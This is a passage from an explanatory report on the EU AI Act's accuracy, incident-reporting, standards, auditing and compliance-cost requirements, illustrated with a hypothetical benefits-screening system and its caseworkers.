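The *feedback loops* that Article 15 tells providers to guard against, in which a system learns from its own errors, can do damage quickly.

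Suppose the provider retrains the system on the office's decisions. The month's records contain 358 refusals, but 196 of those people were eligible, so more than half of the "ineligible" labels are wrong. The office also refused about 113 (11%) of the 1,000 applicants who used an interpreter, compared with about 245 (under 3%) of the other 9,000, although the true share of ineligible applications is 2% in both groups. The next version would learn to rate people who use an interpreter as about four times as likely to be ineligible. It would flag more of them, caseworkers would refuse more of them, and the following year's data would seem to confirm the pattern.

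Ordinary testing may not reveal that a new version has copied the office's past mistakes, because the provider would probably score it against the same records. The more closely it copied those mistakes, the higher it would score. AESIA advises "special care" when the metrics improve without any change to the system, since people may have started giving it inputs it handles well.

AESIA's remedy for the loop is to retrain on the control sample, because the system had no part in deciding those cases. That may leave too few cases for training. If the office sent 500 applications a month through the manual procedure, it would collect only about 120 ineligible ones in a year, which might be enough for testing. A compromise is to train on the full records, after correcting as many labels as possible, and keep the control sample for testing.

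### Updates nobody announced

The log may not reveal that a supplier has updated the underlying model, because the model's name can stay the same.

The easiest way to detect changes in the system is to run a fixed set of files through it every night and compare the outputs with the previous night's. If an update changes the result for 2% of applications, the chance that a set of 200 files includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. This works well for a system that always gives the same output for the same file, but much less well for drafted letters, which vary from run to run even without an update.

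A changed output shows that something is different, but not whether accuracy has improved or declined. The provider no longer knows whether its declared figures hold, so it should repeat the accuracy test and tell deployers if the results have changed. It should also check whether the change counts as a *substantial modification*. CEN/CENELEC, adapting the Act's wording, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The draft logging standard has a separate entry on events that may indicate such a modification.

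### When a drop becomes a reportable incident

Deployers and providers handle most drops in accuracy between themselves, but a provider has to tell the authorities when a fault leads to serious harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published for consultation that September, includes "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. A system can malfunction just by falling short of the performance stated in its technical documentation, so a vague accuracy statement would make a malfunction harder to prove.

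The fault is reportable only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission reads the item on fundamental rights as covering only significant interference on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods.

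On this reading, the fall in recall from 90% to 80% would almost certainly not be reportable, because it costs public money but doesn't deprive any applicant of a right. The jump to 450 wrongful refusals a month might be reportable. The unequal treatment of applicants who use an interpreter is perhaps the most likely to be reportable, and declaring it in the instructions for use probably wouldn't excuse it, since the Commission's examples concern the effect on the group.

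The draft excludes incidents caused by users' own unexpected errors, so a provider might argue that a caseworker, not the system, refused the applicant. The Commission's other examples weaken that argument because they include a doctor's wrong diagnosis as harm indirectly caused by an AI system that misread a scan. It would also be odd to call over-reliance unexpected when Article 14 requires providers to design with automation bias in mind.

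A provider must report an incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for an incident involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that finds an incident and can't reach the provider must report it instead. Valín (2026) adds in *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance With The European Artificial Intelligence* that the authority then has seven days to take measures, which can include withdrawing or banning the system.

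It isn't clear how much of this has any effect yet. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, but the accuracy and oversight requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The duty to investigate can also conflict with the wish to fix things quickly. The provider must investigate the incident without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could hamper a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include software updates, modified log files and overwritten training data. A provider that responded to the wrongful refusals by retraining the model overnight could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The office can protect applicants in the meantime by suspending the system, while the provider preserves the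 faulty version, its settings and its logs.

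## What do standards and auditors check?

The logs, test reports and review notes that a provider and a benefits office collect are of little use to an outsider without criteria to judge them by. The EU meant harmonised standards to supply most of those criteria. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one, EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work. CEN and CENELEC have not finished their general standard on accuracy, so an auditor examining the benefits system today would have to judge it mainly against the figures its provider declared.

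### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft standard to two votes. In the first, called a *public enquiry*, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. A committee of experts then revises it, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, and citation brings the presumption of conformity.

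| Standard | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry, from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | English draft out in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
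| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Testing computer vision | Enquiry closed in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Testing language systems | In development in July 2026 |

EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. None of the other standards appears to have passed a final vote by early December.

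Anyone looking for the accuracy standard can easily order the wrong document, because the parts of the trustworthiness framework have been renumbered. CEN/CENELEC originally planned part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", and texts up to early 2026 refer to it that way. The committee has since made transparency part 2, accuracy part 4 and robustness part 5. The German catalogue entry for the new part 2 still has the old title above an abstract about transparency.

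CEN/CENELEC began work on part 4, which covers accuracy, under its new number on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed at the time. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, part 4 would have to reach enquiry around now to be ready by December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone systems start. Many providers will probably have to write their first accuracy declarations without the standard.

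Two narrower standards are further along, or at least older. CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026) covers how to evaluate computer vision, so it would suit the melanoma detector. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to evaluate systems that process language, so it could help the software company test its draft letters. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed ISO/IEC 23282 as under development in July. Neither standard is aimed at the company's main product, which sorts applications by how likely they are to be ineligible.

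### What EN 18286 asks for

A *quality management system* is the set of procedures a provider uses to make sure its products comply. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reprints much of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, parts of which may have changed before approval. The draft covers an AI system's whole life, including design, data, suppliers, updates, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It also requires the provider to document a strategy for meeting each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

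The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" only as the system fulfilling the regulations, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also includes what customers expect. A benefits office that wants fast answers or fewer false alarms should therefore put them in its contract rather than rely on the provider's compliance with EN 18286.

The draft also distinguishes *verification*, which establishes that a system meets its specified requirements, from *validation*, which also establishes that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. Suppose the software company requires a raw accuracy of at least 94%. Its system scores 94.9% and passes verification, but it should fail validation because a system that flagged nobody would score 98%. An auditor who asks only for the result will miss this, but can catch it by also asking why the company chose that requirement.

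Under the draft, providers can show that they meet a requirement by using harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, "common specifications" (the European Commission's substitute for standards), other standards, or their own technical solutions. Only the last two are available for the benefits system's accuracy. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. The software company could follow EN 18286 fully and be presumed to meet the quality management requirements, but it would still have to prove by other means that a recall of 90% is appropriate.

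ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped develop the standard, expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This seems plausible for some kinds of failure, since an auditor could check whether a company has a procedure for retesting after updates and whether it followed that procedure for a particular update. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce a system that performs badly.

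### Why standards prescribe methods and rarely scores

Standards for ordinary products often contain numerical limits. A standard for kettles, for example, can limit how much current leaks to the casing, because the same current does about the same harm from any kettle. But how accurate an AI system needs to be depends on its role, and any minimum in the planned accuracy standard would have to suit benefits screening, hiring software and melanoma detectors alike.

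A single minimum for precision would cause problems even if it applied only to benefits software. Precision depends on the share of applications that are ineligible, so a minimum of 25% would forbid the software in an office where that share is 1% and allow the same software where it is 4%. A standard could instead set minimums for recall and the false-alarm rate, which depend less on the mix of cases. But the committee would then have to decide how many delayed rent payments are acceptable to prevent one overpayment, a political choice that technical experts have no mandate to make.

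The need for consensus is probably another reason. Companies that would have to meet a threshold help write the standard, and they will find it easier to agree on how to calculate recall than on a minimum that some of their own products would fail.

A standard on how to measure accuracy can still be demanding. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer vision draft contains requirements on how to implement its metrics and guidance on how to select and interpret them. If the accuracy standard required providers to report the counts behind each metric, the margin of error and the results for each group, the bare claim "94.9% accurate" would no longer be enough. Buyers could also compare two products more fairly. However, a provider could still measure a poor system correctly and then declare the result appropriate. To prevent that, somebody else, such as a sector regulator or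 a buyer in its contract, has to set the minimum acceptable result.

The Commission's review checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which makes it hard for a standard to leave everything to the provider. Rules for calculating a metric can meet both criteria, but a clause that lets each provider pick its own minimum might not. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

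### The arguments over speed and openness

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures as exceptional and temporary, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

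There is a good case for hurrying, because without standards each provider has to work out its own methods and hope that authorities accept them, which is hardest for small companies. CEN and CENELEC also kept some of the usual checks. The small group must show its drafts to the working groups, and anyone can still take part in the public enquiry.

The drawback of skipping the formal vote is that the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability organisation points out that a draft standard on accuracy does not require error rates for each group. The committee could agree and still publish the draft unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, providers could rely on the weaker version until a new one came out.

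The speed-up has also missed its target so far. With less than a month of 2026 left, only EN 18286 is ready, and its status entry on iTeh Standards suggests that it went through a formal vote after all.

A separate dispute concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, Euronews (2025) reported. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents made public.

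The European Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part because industry has the technical knowledge and is the main user of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The campaigners' figures are close to this, since they leave 45% for people who represent neither companies nor consultancies. Outsiders can't easily check either count, because the committee's internal member list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

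The Commission argued against disclosing the minutes and working documents because a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished version, and because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited. The speed-up weakens the argument about the enquiry, because a standard can now be published before the committee has dealt with the comments.

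When the campaigners first asked about the standards bodies, the European Commission (2025) said it was "not responsible for the content they produce". It later acknowledged a duty to monitor the process in detail, which follows from a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. The decision does not settle whether CEN and CENELEC are transparent enough, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations.

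This matters for accuracy because the committee's choices will affect what providers have to reveal. A rule requiring providers to disclose error rates for each group would cost them money and expose some bad products. If the committee left the rule out, the public couldn't see who had argued against it.

Standards are easier to access once they are in force. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. An organisation that represents benefit claimants should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission without buying it. The wider rules may also change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

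### Planning an audit of the benefits system

The Act doesn't require an outside audit of the benefits system. Suppose the office hires an auditor anyway before it renews the software contract. The contract gives the auditor access to the technical documentation and a test copy of the system.

The auditor and the office first agree on the scope, here version 3.2 from January to June. They also agree on the *audit criteria*, the requirements the auditor will judge the evidence against. These are the accuracy statement in the instructions for use and the office's duties as a deployer.

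Auditors also have to decide whether to include the caseworkers in the audit. If they check only the software, they could confirm every declared figure and still not discover that the office wrongly refuses 196 eligible people a month.

Next, the auditor requests documents:

- the instructions for use, for the figures that the company declared;
- the signed test reports, and a file with the system's output and the correct answer for each of the 10,000 test applications;
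- the risk management records, including the minimum recall and precision that the company set;
- the history of updates;
- the office's logs, rechecked flags and forced-error tests;
- complaints and appeals from applicants.

Auditors can find problems by checking dates. If the company wrote down a minimum recall of 85% the day after it got the test results, the system had no chance of failing, because the company already knew its score. If the logs show that the office switched to version 3.3 in April, the declared figures, which describe only one version, don't cover half of the audit period.

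When a test report is missing, the company may have lost it or may never have done the test. The auditor should report that the company could not show the evidence, without assuming either explanation.

### Testing the declared figures

The auditor can use the results file to quickly recount the hits, misses and false alarms and recalculate the declared figures. This catches arithmetic mistakes and applications that someone left out of the test without saying so.

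The auditor then looks for weaknesses in the test. Suppose 40 of the 200 ineligible applications came from households whose earlier applications were in the training data, and the system found all 40. Without them, recall is 140 / 160 = 87.5%, give or take 5 points. The original 90% could still be right, so the auditor can't call it false. The company's statement that it used none of the test applications for development is also literally true. But a buyer would want to know that the shared households made the test easier than it looked.

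The answer key needs the same treatment. The company had a third caseworker settle disagreements. Suppose that caseworker had already seen the system's flag in 15 of the 180 cases counted as correct flags. If all 15 applicants were in fact eligible, recall would be 165 / 185, or 89%, and precision would be 165 / 670, or 25% instead of 27%. The doubt barely matters with 15 cases, but it would matter a lot with 100.

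Recalculation covers only the applications in the original test, so the audit also needs new cases. The auditor has two experienced caseworkers from another office judge a sample of a recent month's 10,000 applications without seeing which ones the model flagged. With 300 flagged files, the margin of error on precision is about 5 percentage points.

Recall takes more work. Suppose the caseworkers read the 1,000 unflagged files that scored closest to the cut-off and find 15 misses. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 8,330. Each miss in that random sample stands for about eight in the whole group, which has a large effect on the estimate:

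| Misses in the random 1,000 | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 92% |
| 1 | 23 | 89% |
| 2 | 32 | 85% |

A single file moves the recall estimate by three or four points, even after caseworkers have read 2,000 unflagged files. The table also treats the month's 180 correct flags as known, although that number is only an estimate from the sample of 300. An auditor who reported 89% recall from this test without a range would overstate its precision, which is a mistake audits are meant to catch.

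The auditor can also use the test copy for an experiment that takes less work. The auditor takes 200 eligible applications from people who didn't use an interpreter and runs each one twice, changing only the box that says whether they did. Suppose the system flags 6 of the originals (3%) and 38 of the altered copies (19%). Since nothing else differs, the box must be causing the extra flags. In real use, the system wrongly flags 25% of eligible applicants who use an interpreter, so the other 6 points probably come from details these applicants tend to share, such as foreign employers. The company could start by removing the box from the inputs, but it should then test again because the system may learn to infer interpreter use from the remaining details.

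### Interviews and findings

Interviews work best when they concern particular files. A caseworker asked how she reviews flags will tend to describe the official procedure, and may sincerely believe she follows it. If the auditor opens a file she refused on 14 May and asks what she checked, the auditor can compare her answer with the log.

Suppose the caseworkers say they always phone the employer when a declared income differs from the tax record. The auditor picks 50 refusals where the two differed and finds notes of a call in 20. Either the caseworkers made fewer calls than they think or they didn't write them down. The auditor can ask the employers in a few of the other 30 cases whether they got a call, if data protection law allows it. It also helps to interview caseworkers without their managers, and to ask the managers separately about daily targets.

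Rechecking 100 refusals may be the auditor's most important test of the office. If the caseworkers perform as assumed earlier, about 55 of these applicants, give or take 10, will turn out to be eligible. The auditor could not learn this from the figures in the company's instructions, because they describe the system's flags before anyone reviews them.

Auditors usually build a finding from what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what follows from it. The finding on repeat households could read:

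The instructions state that the system finds 90% of ineligible applications, give or take 4 points. In the company's test, 40 of the 200 ineligible applications came from households whose earlier applications were in the training data. Without those 40, the system found 140 of 160 (87.5%, give or take 5 points). The company had searched for identical files, but not for repeat applicants. The declared figure may be too high for first-time applicants. The company should repeat the test with new households only, and correct the instructions if the result differs.

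The auditor sends the draft to the company and the office so they can correct factual errors, then ranks the findings by how much harm they involve, with the wrongful refusals at the top. The conclusion should be narrow, for instance that the declared precision held for version 3.2 in this office from January to June, because no audit could establish that the system is accurate in general.

### Who does the checking?

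Few organisations will pay for an audit as thorough as this one. The usual alternatives differ in who does the checking, what the checkers can see and whether they measure anything themselves.

| Check | Independence | Access | New accuracy measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None needed | Everything the provider has | Only if the provider chooses |
| Notified body | Outside body, paid by the provider | Documentation and data, the model if necessary | Sometimes |
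| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Outside body, paid by its client | Management records and staff | Not normally |
| Bank model validation | Separate from the developers, often in the same bank | Model, data and outcomes, but less for bought models | Usually |

In self-assessment under the Act, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process matches them. Nobody else has to repeat the accuracy test. The provider's staff know the system best, so they are good at finding faults, but they also have an incentive to interpret borderline results favorably.

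A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. It examines the provider's documentation and can get access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the Act tells it to run adequate tests of its own, where appropriate. It may examine the trained model only when this is necessary and other reasonable means have failed. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which puts some pressure on the body to be lenient, though the Act forbids it to give the provider consultancy services.

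The delay in the standards affects who needs a notified body. A provider of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists when the duties begin, it will have to use a notified body. The benefits company can assess itself with or without them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies often advertise their certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. Neither sets an accuracy requirement for particular products. A certifier might check that the software company has a testing procedure and look at some records, but it wouldn't normally measure the product's recall.

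An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. The European Commission assessed the standard as a possible basis for the Act's quality management requirement and rejected it, because the standard defines "risk" differently and has a different overall objective. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk includes anything uncertain that could affect the organisation's aims. In the draft of EN 18286, it means the likelihood and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. A lost contract could count as a risk under the first definition but not the second. An office that receives a certificate should also read its scope, which may not cover the product the office is buying.

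Banks have a longer tradition of retesting models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that predict loan defaults. It called for "effective challenge" by people who had the expertise to find faults, the standing to get them fixed and no stake in the model's approval. These validators checked whether the model's design made sense, monitored how it performed and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted a 3% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers and 60 defaulted instead of about 30, the validators would ask the developers to explain the difference.

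US regulators have since moved towards a lighter approach. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not expect them to validate every model each year, and said it was considering wider changes. Banks should check the current guidance before treating the 2011 text as a rule.

The 2011 guidance also applied to models that banks bought from others, which is the most useful point for a benefits office. A bank that couldn't see the code was still expected to test the product on data from its own customers. The benefits office is in much the same position and can recheck 300 flags without the company's code. It would find the comparison with outcomes harder to copy, because it rarely learns which approvals were wrong.

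### A public audit of nine algorithms

Public audit offices have an advantage over all these checkers, because the organisations they examine neither choose nor pay them. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The audit included simple and complex algorithms that affected citizens or businesses.

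The auditors used a framework they had developed the year before. Its questions cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethics. For each algorithm, they examined whether the responsible body had the main risks under control.

Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from poor control over performance to possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, the migration directorate of the justice ministry and the office for identity data each fell short in several areas. The migration directorate and the identity office had also outsourced their algorithms without properly agreeing who was responsible for what.

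This was mainly an audit of controls. An algorithm could meet the basic requirements because its owner had sound procedures for monitoring performance, even if the auditors had not measured its error rate themselves. That is a reasonable way to cover nine very different algorithms, and poor control is a good reason to look more closely. But if the Court of Audit had examined the benefits office this way, it might have accepted well-kept monthly reports as sufficient. It would have had to reopen some refusals to find out that more than half were wrong.

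## How much work and money does compliance take?

Much of the public debate about the cost of the AI Act goes back to one study, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2021), which came out three years before the Act became law. The European Commission paid for the study, and the Brussels think tank CEPS carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. It estimated that five requirements the Commission was then planning would together cost €29,277 a year for an average system.

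The researchers used the Standard Cost Model, a common way to estimate the burden of a regulation. It breaks each requirement into activities, gives each activity a standard number of minutes and multiplies the minutes by a wage. The minutes came from tables that the German government uses, and the wage was €32 an hour, the EU average in the information and communication sector. Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought this wage was too low for AI specialists. The researchers then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

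| Requirement | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 86 hours |
| Documentation | €4,390 | 37 hours, a twentieth of a data officer's post |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 113 hours |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27 hours, software, a tenth of a data scientist's post |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 79 hours, security testing, a twentieth of a data scientist's post |

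The reference system was a hypothetical one that cost €170,000 to develop, so compliance came to about 17% of its value.

Only 20 of the 79 hours in the last row are for accuracy, and nearly half are for security testing. In those 20 hours, the provider has to calculate an established metric, explain it to laypeople, obtain outside test data and calculate further metrics. The oversight figure is a rough guess. Renda and colleagues say the requirement doesn't fit the standard tables well because the type of oversight varies so much.

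The study's largest cost estimate is for the quality management system. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, setting one up and taking one product through conformity assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. These numbers come mostly from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, though 6 of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop found them the most realistic. They include outside audits, which the software company in the benefits example doesn't need because it assesses itself. Without the audits, the one-off cost is €124,900 to €224,900. None of the figures includes legal advice, which the researchers found costs €250 to €1,600 an hour.

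### How the figures were misquoted

The AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, according to Mueller in the Center for Data Innovation press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Tech Monitor, which repeated the figure, describes the center as part of a pro-industry US think tank.

The €31 billion comes from applying the 17% to all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, using the study's higher market forecast. But the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and companies already do some of the required work. With both adjustments, the study's own tables give €2.4 billion for the same five years, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) correctly makes both objections, though CEPS was defending its own work.

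The center also claimed that a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. It was wrong to call this company typical, because the figure is the top of the range for a provider that starts without a quality management system, and a deployer doesn't need one. CEPS's reply to this claim was less convincing. It said the center had probably added the one-off and yearly costs of quality management together, but the study adds them too, and gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company of 100 people.

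### What the 2026 amendment is supposed to save

Newer official figures still rely heavily on the 2021 study. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, there were no reliable calculations of the Act's costs to businesses because most of it didn't apply yet. The Commission therefore reused its 2021 maximum of about €10,000 per high-risk system for companies that follow standard business practice. That is roughly the sum of the first three rows in the table. The Commission had treated accuracy as something competent companies ensure anyway, and oversight as a cost for deployers.

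The Commission expected its proposal to save €297 million to €433 million a year. About €223 million of this came from dropping the duty to ensure AI literacy, assuming 222,750 companies would each save up to €1,000. Lawmakers kept a weaker version of that duty, so the real saving is probably smaller. Simpler documentation for small mid-caps accounted for only €2.5 million. No part of the total came from cheaper accuracy tests or less human oversight.

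Most of the remaining estimated saving, €68 million to €204 million, came from delaying the high-risk rules until standards were available. To estimate this, the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. It calculated that compliance without standards would cost 34% more on average. The published percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered that question, and 40% of those gave no figure. The average is 34% if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise it to about 57%, so the saving could be larger than the Commission estimated, but figures from 9 or 18 volunteers are a poor basis for either average.

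These figures have been misquoted too. Nearly all of the savings of at least €225 million a year are the literacy saving, but Eunews (2025) attributed them to relief for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, a figure that the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, gives for the whole package of digital reforms. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, considers the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided.

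Companies budgeting for compliance also get little help from the market. In *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a software company's blog post, Wondrasek complains of estimates that range from €50,000 to €500,000 with no explanation of what they include.

### Counting the hours in the benefits example

A more useful estimate starts from the number of files people have to read. It assumes that each file takes 15 minutes and that an hour of work costs €40, the rate in the Commission's 2025 document. Reading 670 flagged files takes about 168 hours a month, roughly one full-time post. Measuring recall from a random sample requires labelling 6,950 applications, which takes about 1,740 hours.

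| Task | Who pays | How often | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 6,950 test applications | Provider | Per test set | 1,740 | €69,500 |
| Add a second reader, and a third for disagreements | Provider | Per test set | 1,820 | €73,000 |
| Review 670 flags a month | Each office | Every year | 2,010 | €80,400 |
| Recheck 100 flagged and 500 unflagged files a month | Each office | Every year | 1,800 | €72,000 |
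| Run a forced-error test with 68 files | Each office | Per test | 50 | €2,000 |

(The second row assumes that the first two readers disagree on 5% of files. The last row includes time for two experienced caseworkers to prepare the files.)

These numbers are far higher than those in the 2021 study. Labelling the test set takes one reader 87 times the 20 hours the study allowed for accuracy. If the office funded only a tenth of a post for oversight, its caseworkers would have about 90 seconds for each flag. Renda and colleagues allowed an outside body 19 hours to check robustness and accuracy, but one reader would need 575 hours to label the 2,300 files in the auditor's fresh sample.

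The provider's estimate depends most on how it collects the test cases. Doubling the minutes per file doubles the cost, but collecting eligible and ineligible applications separately cuts the number of files from 6,950 to 596, and the labelling from 1,740 hours to 149. The 149 hours are a minimum, because finding ineligible applications that caseworkers missed takes extra reading. A provider that used random sampling to measure recall for applicants who use an interpreter would need 69,500 files, or almost nine years of full-time reading.

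The office's review workload depends on the number of flags and the time spent on each one. A cut-off that produced 400 flags a month would need 100 hours of review instead of 168, but more ineligible applications would get through.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't have to double the office's costs. Suppose she reads only the 358 files that the first caseworker wants to refuse, without knowing the first caseworker's decision, and the office refuses an applicant only if both agree. This takes about 90 hours a month. If she is as accurate as the first caseworker and their mistakes are independent, wrongful refusals fall from 196 to 78. Preventing each one costs the office about €30, though it also pays benefits to 16 more ineligible applicants. The real gain would be smaller, because the two would make some of the same mistakes.

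### Which costs does the law add?

A careful company would do some of this work without the Act. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing practice would reduce the compliance cost from 17% of a system's value to 11% by 2025. They ranked industries by data use and assumed that the most data-intensive one already did half of the required work, but they didn't measure what companies were doing.

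Even without the Act, the software company would surely test its product before selling it, but it might use a few hundred old refusals whose answers it already had. The Act adds duties to set thresholds beforehand, report results for specific groups and keep signed records. It doesn't set a sample size or require two readers, so the extra cost depends largely on how strictly the company interprets "appropriate".

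How much extra work the office takes on depends on what it would do otherwise. If its caseworkers used to read 670 randomly chosen files a month, reviewing 670 flagged files instead takes no additional time. If it would have refused flagged applicants automatically, all 2,010 hours a year are extra, although data protection law might have required much of that work anyway. Rechecking unflagged files is probably the clearest case of extra work, because few offices would reopen approved applications without a reason.

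### Small firms and public bodies

Small providers pay more per employee. Based on the study's figures, a company of 50 people without a quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or about €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. A company of 100 would pay about €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. These figures include outside audits and assume that half of most set-up costs don't depend on company size.

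The amended Act lets smaller companies use simpler documentation and quality management. This reduces their paperwork but not the size of their tests, because a provider with 5 employees needs as many test cases as one with 5,000.

Many small firms aren't sure what they have to do. When the Commission asked a panel of them about difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, while 12% named a lack of resources. Standards should reduce the uncertainty, but they take work to apply. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that implementing just one takes 6 to 12 months.

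A provider that sells to fifty public offices can spread the cost of a test set with two readers, about €142,500, over all of them, or €2,850 each. But each office must then pay about €152,000 a year for its own review and rechecks. A public budget that covers the software but not the staff time would leave out most of the cost.

Templates would save relatively little of the compliance work. In the 2021 study, documentation and information for users take about 150 hours per system. If templates cut that by a quarter, the reduction the Commission assumed for small mid-caps, a provider would save about 38 hours.

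A shared test set could save much more. If the fifty offices each contributed 139 randomly chosen applications, they would have 6,950 in total, and two-reader labelling would take each office about 71 hours. Every provider could then run its system on the same cases, and buyers could compare the results. Small firms at the study's workshop asked for such shared platforms, and other participants pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

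Someone would have to run the shared set and keep its answers secret, or providers would tune their systems to it. The offices would need a legal basis for sharing applicants' data, and would have to relabel many of the cases whenever the eligibility rules changed. The set could only serve offices that apply the same rules, so one set for the whole EU wouldn't work.

### Does cheap compliance mean fewer checks?

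A good argument against making compliance as cheap as possible is that the easiest way to save money is to read fewer files or read them faster. The Act specifies many documents but no sample size or minimum time per file. A provider could spend 20 hours calculating metrics from old labels, fill in a template and have documentation that looks complete. Its customers would still not know how many ineligible applications the system misses.

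If caseworkers spent 4 minutes on each flag instead of 15, the office would save about 123 hours a month, or €4,900. But if they then cleared only 40% of the false flags instead of 60%, wrongful refusals would rise from 196 to 294 a month. The office would have saved €50 for each additional person it wrongly refused, and a single appeal could easily cost more than that.

Expensive compliance doesn't guarantee better checks. A company can spend €200,000 on a quality management system and still test its product on the wrong cases, while a forced-error test costs about €2,000. It makes sense to simplify documents where possible, especially for small firms, and to spend the money on labelling and review. The 2026 amendment simplifies the documents but doesn't require that spending.

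## Are the duties enforced?

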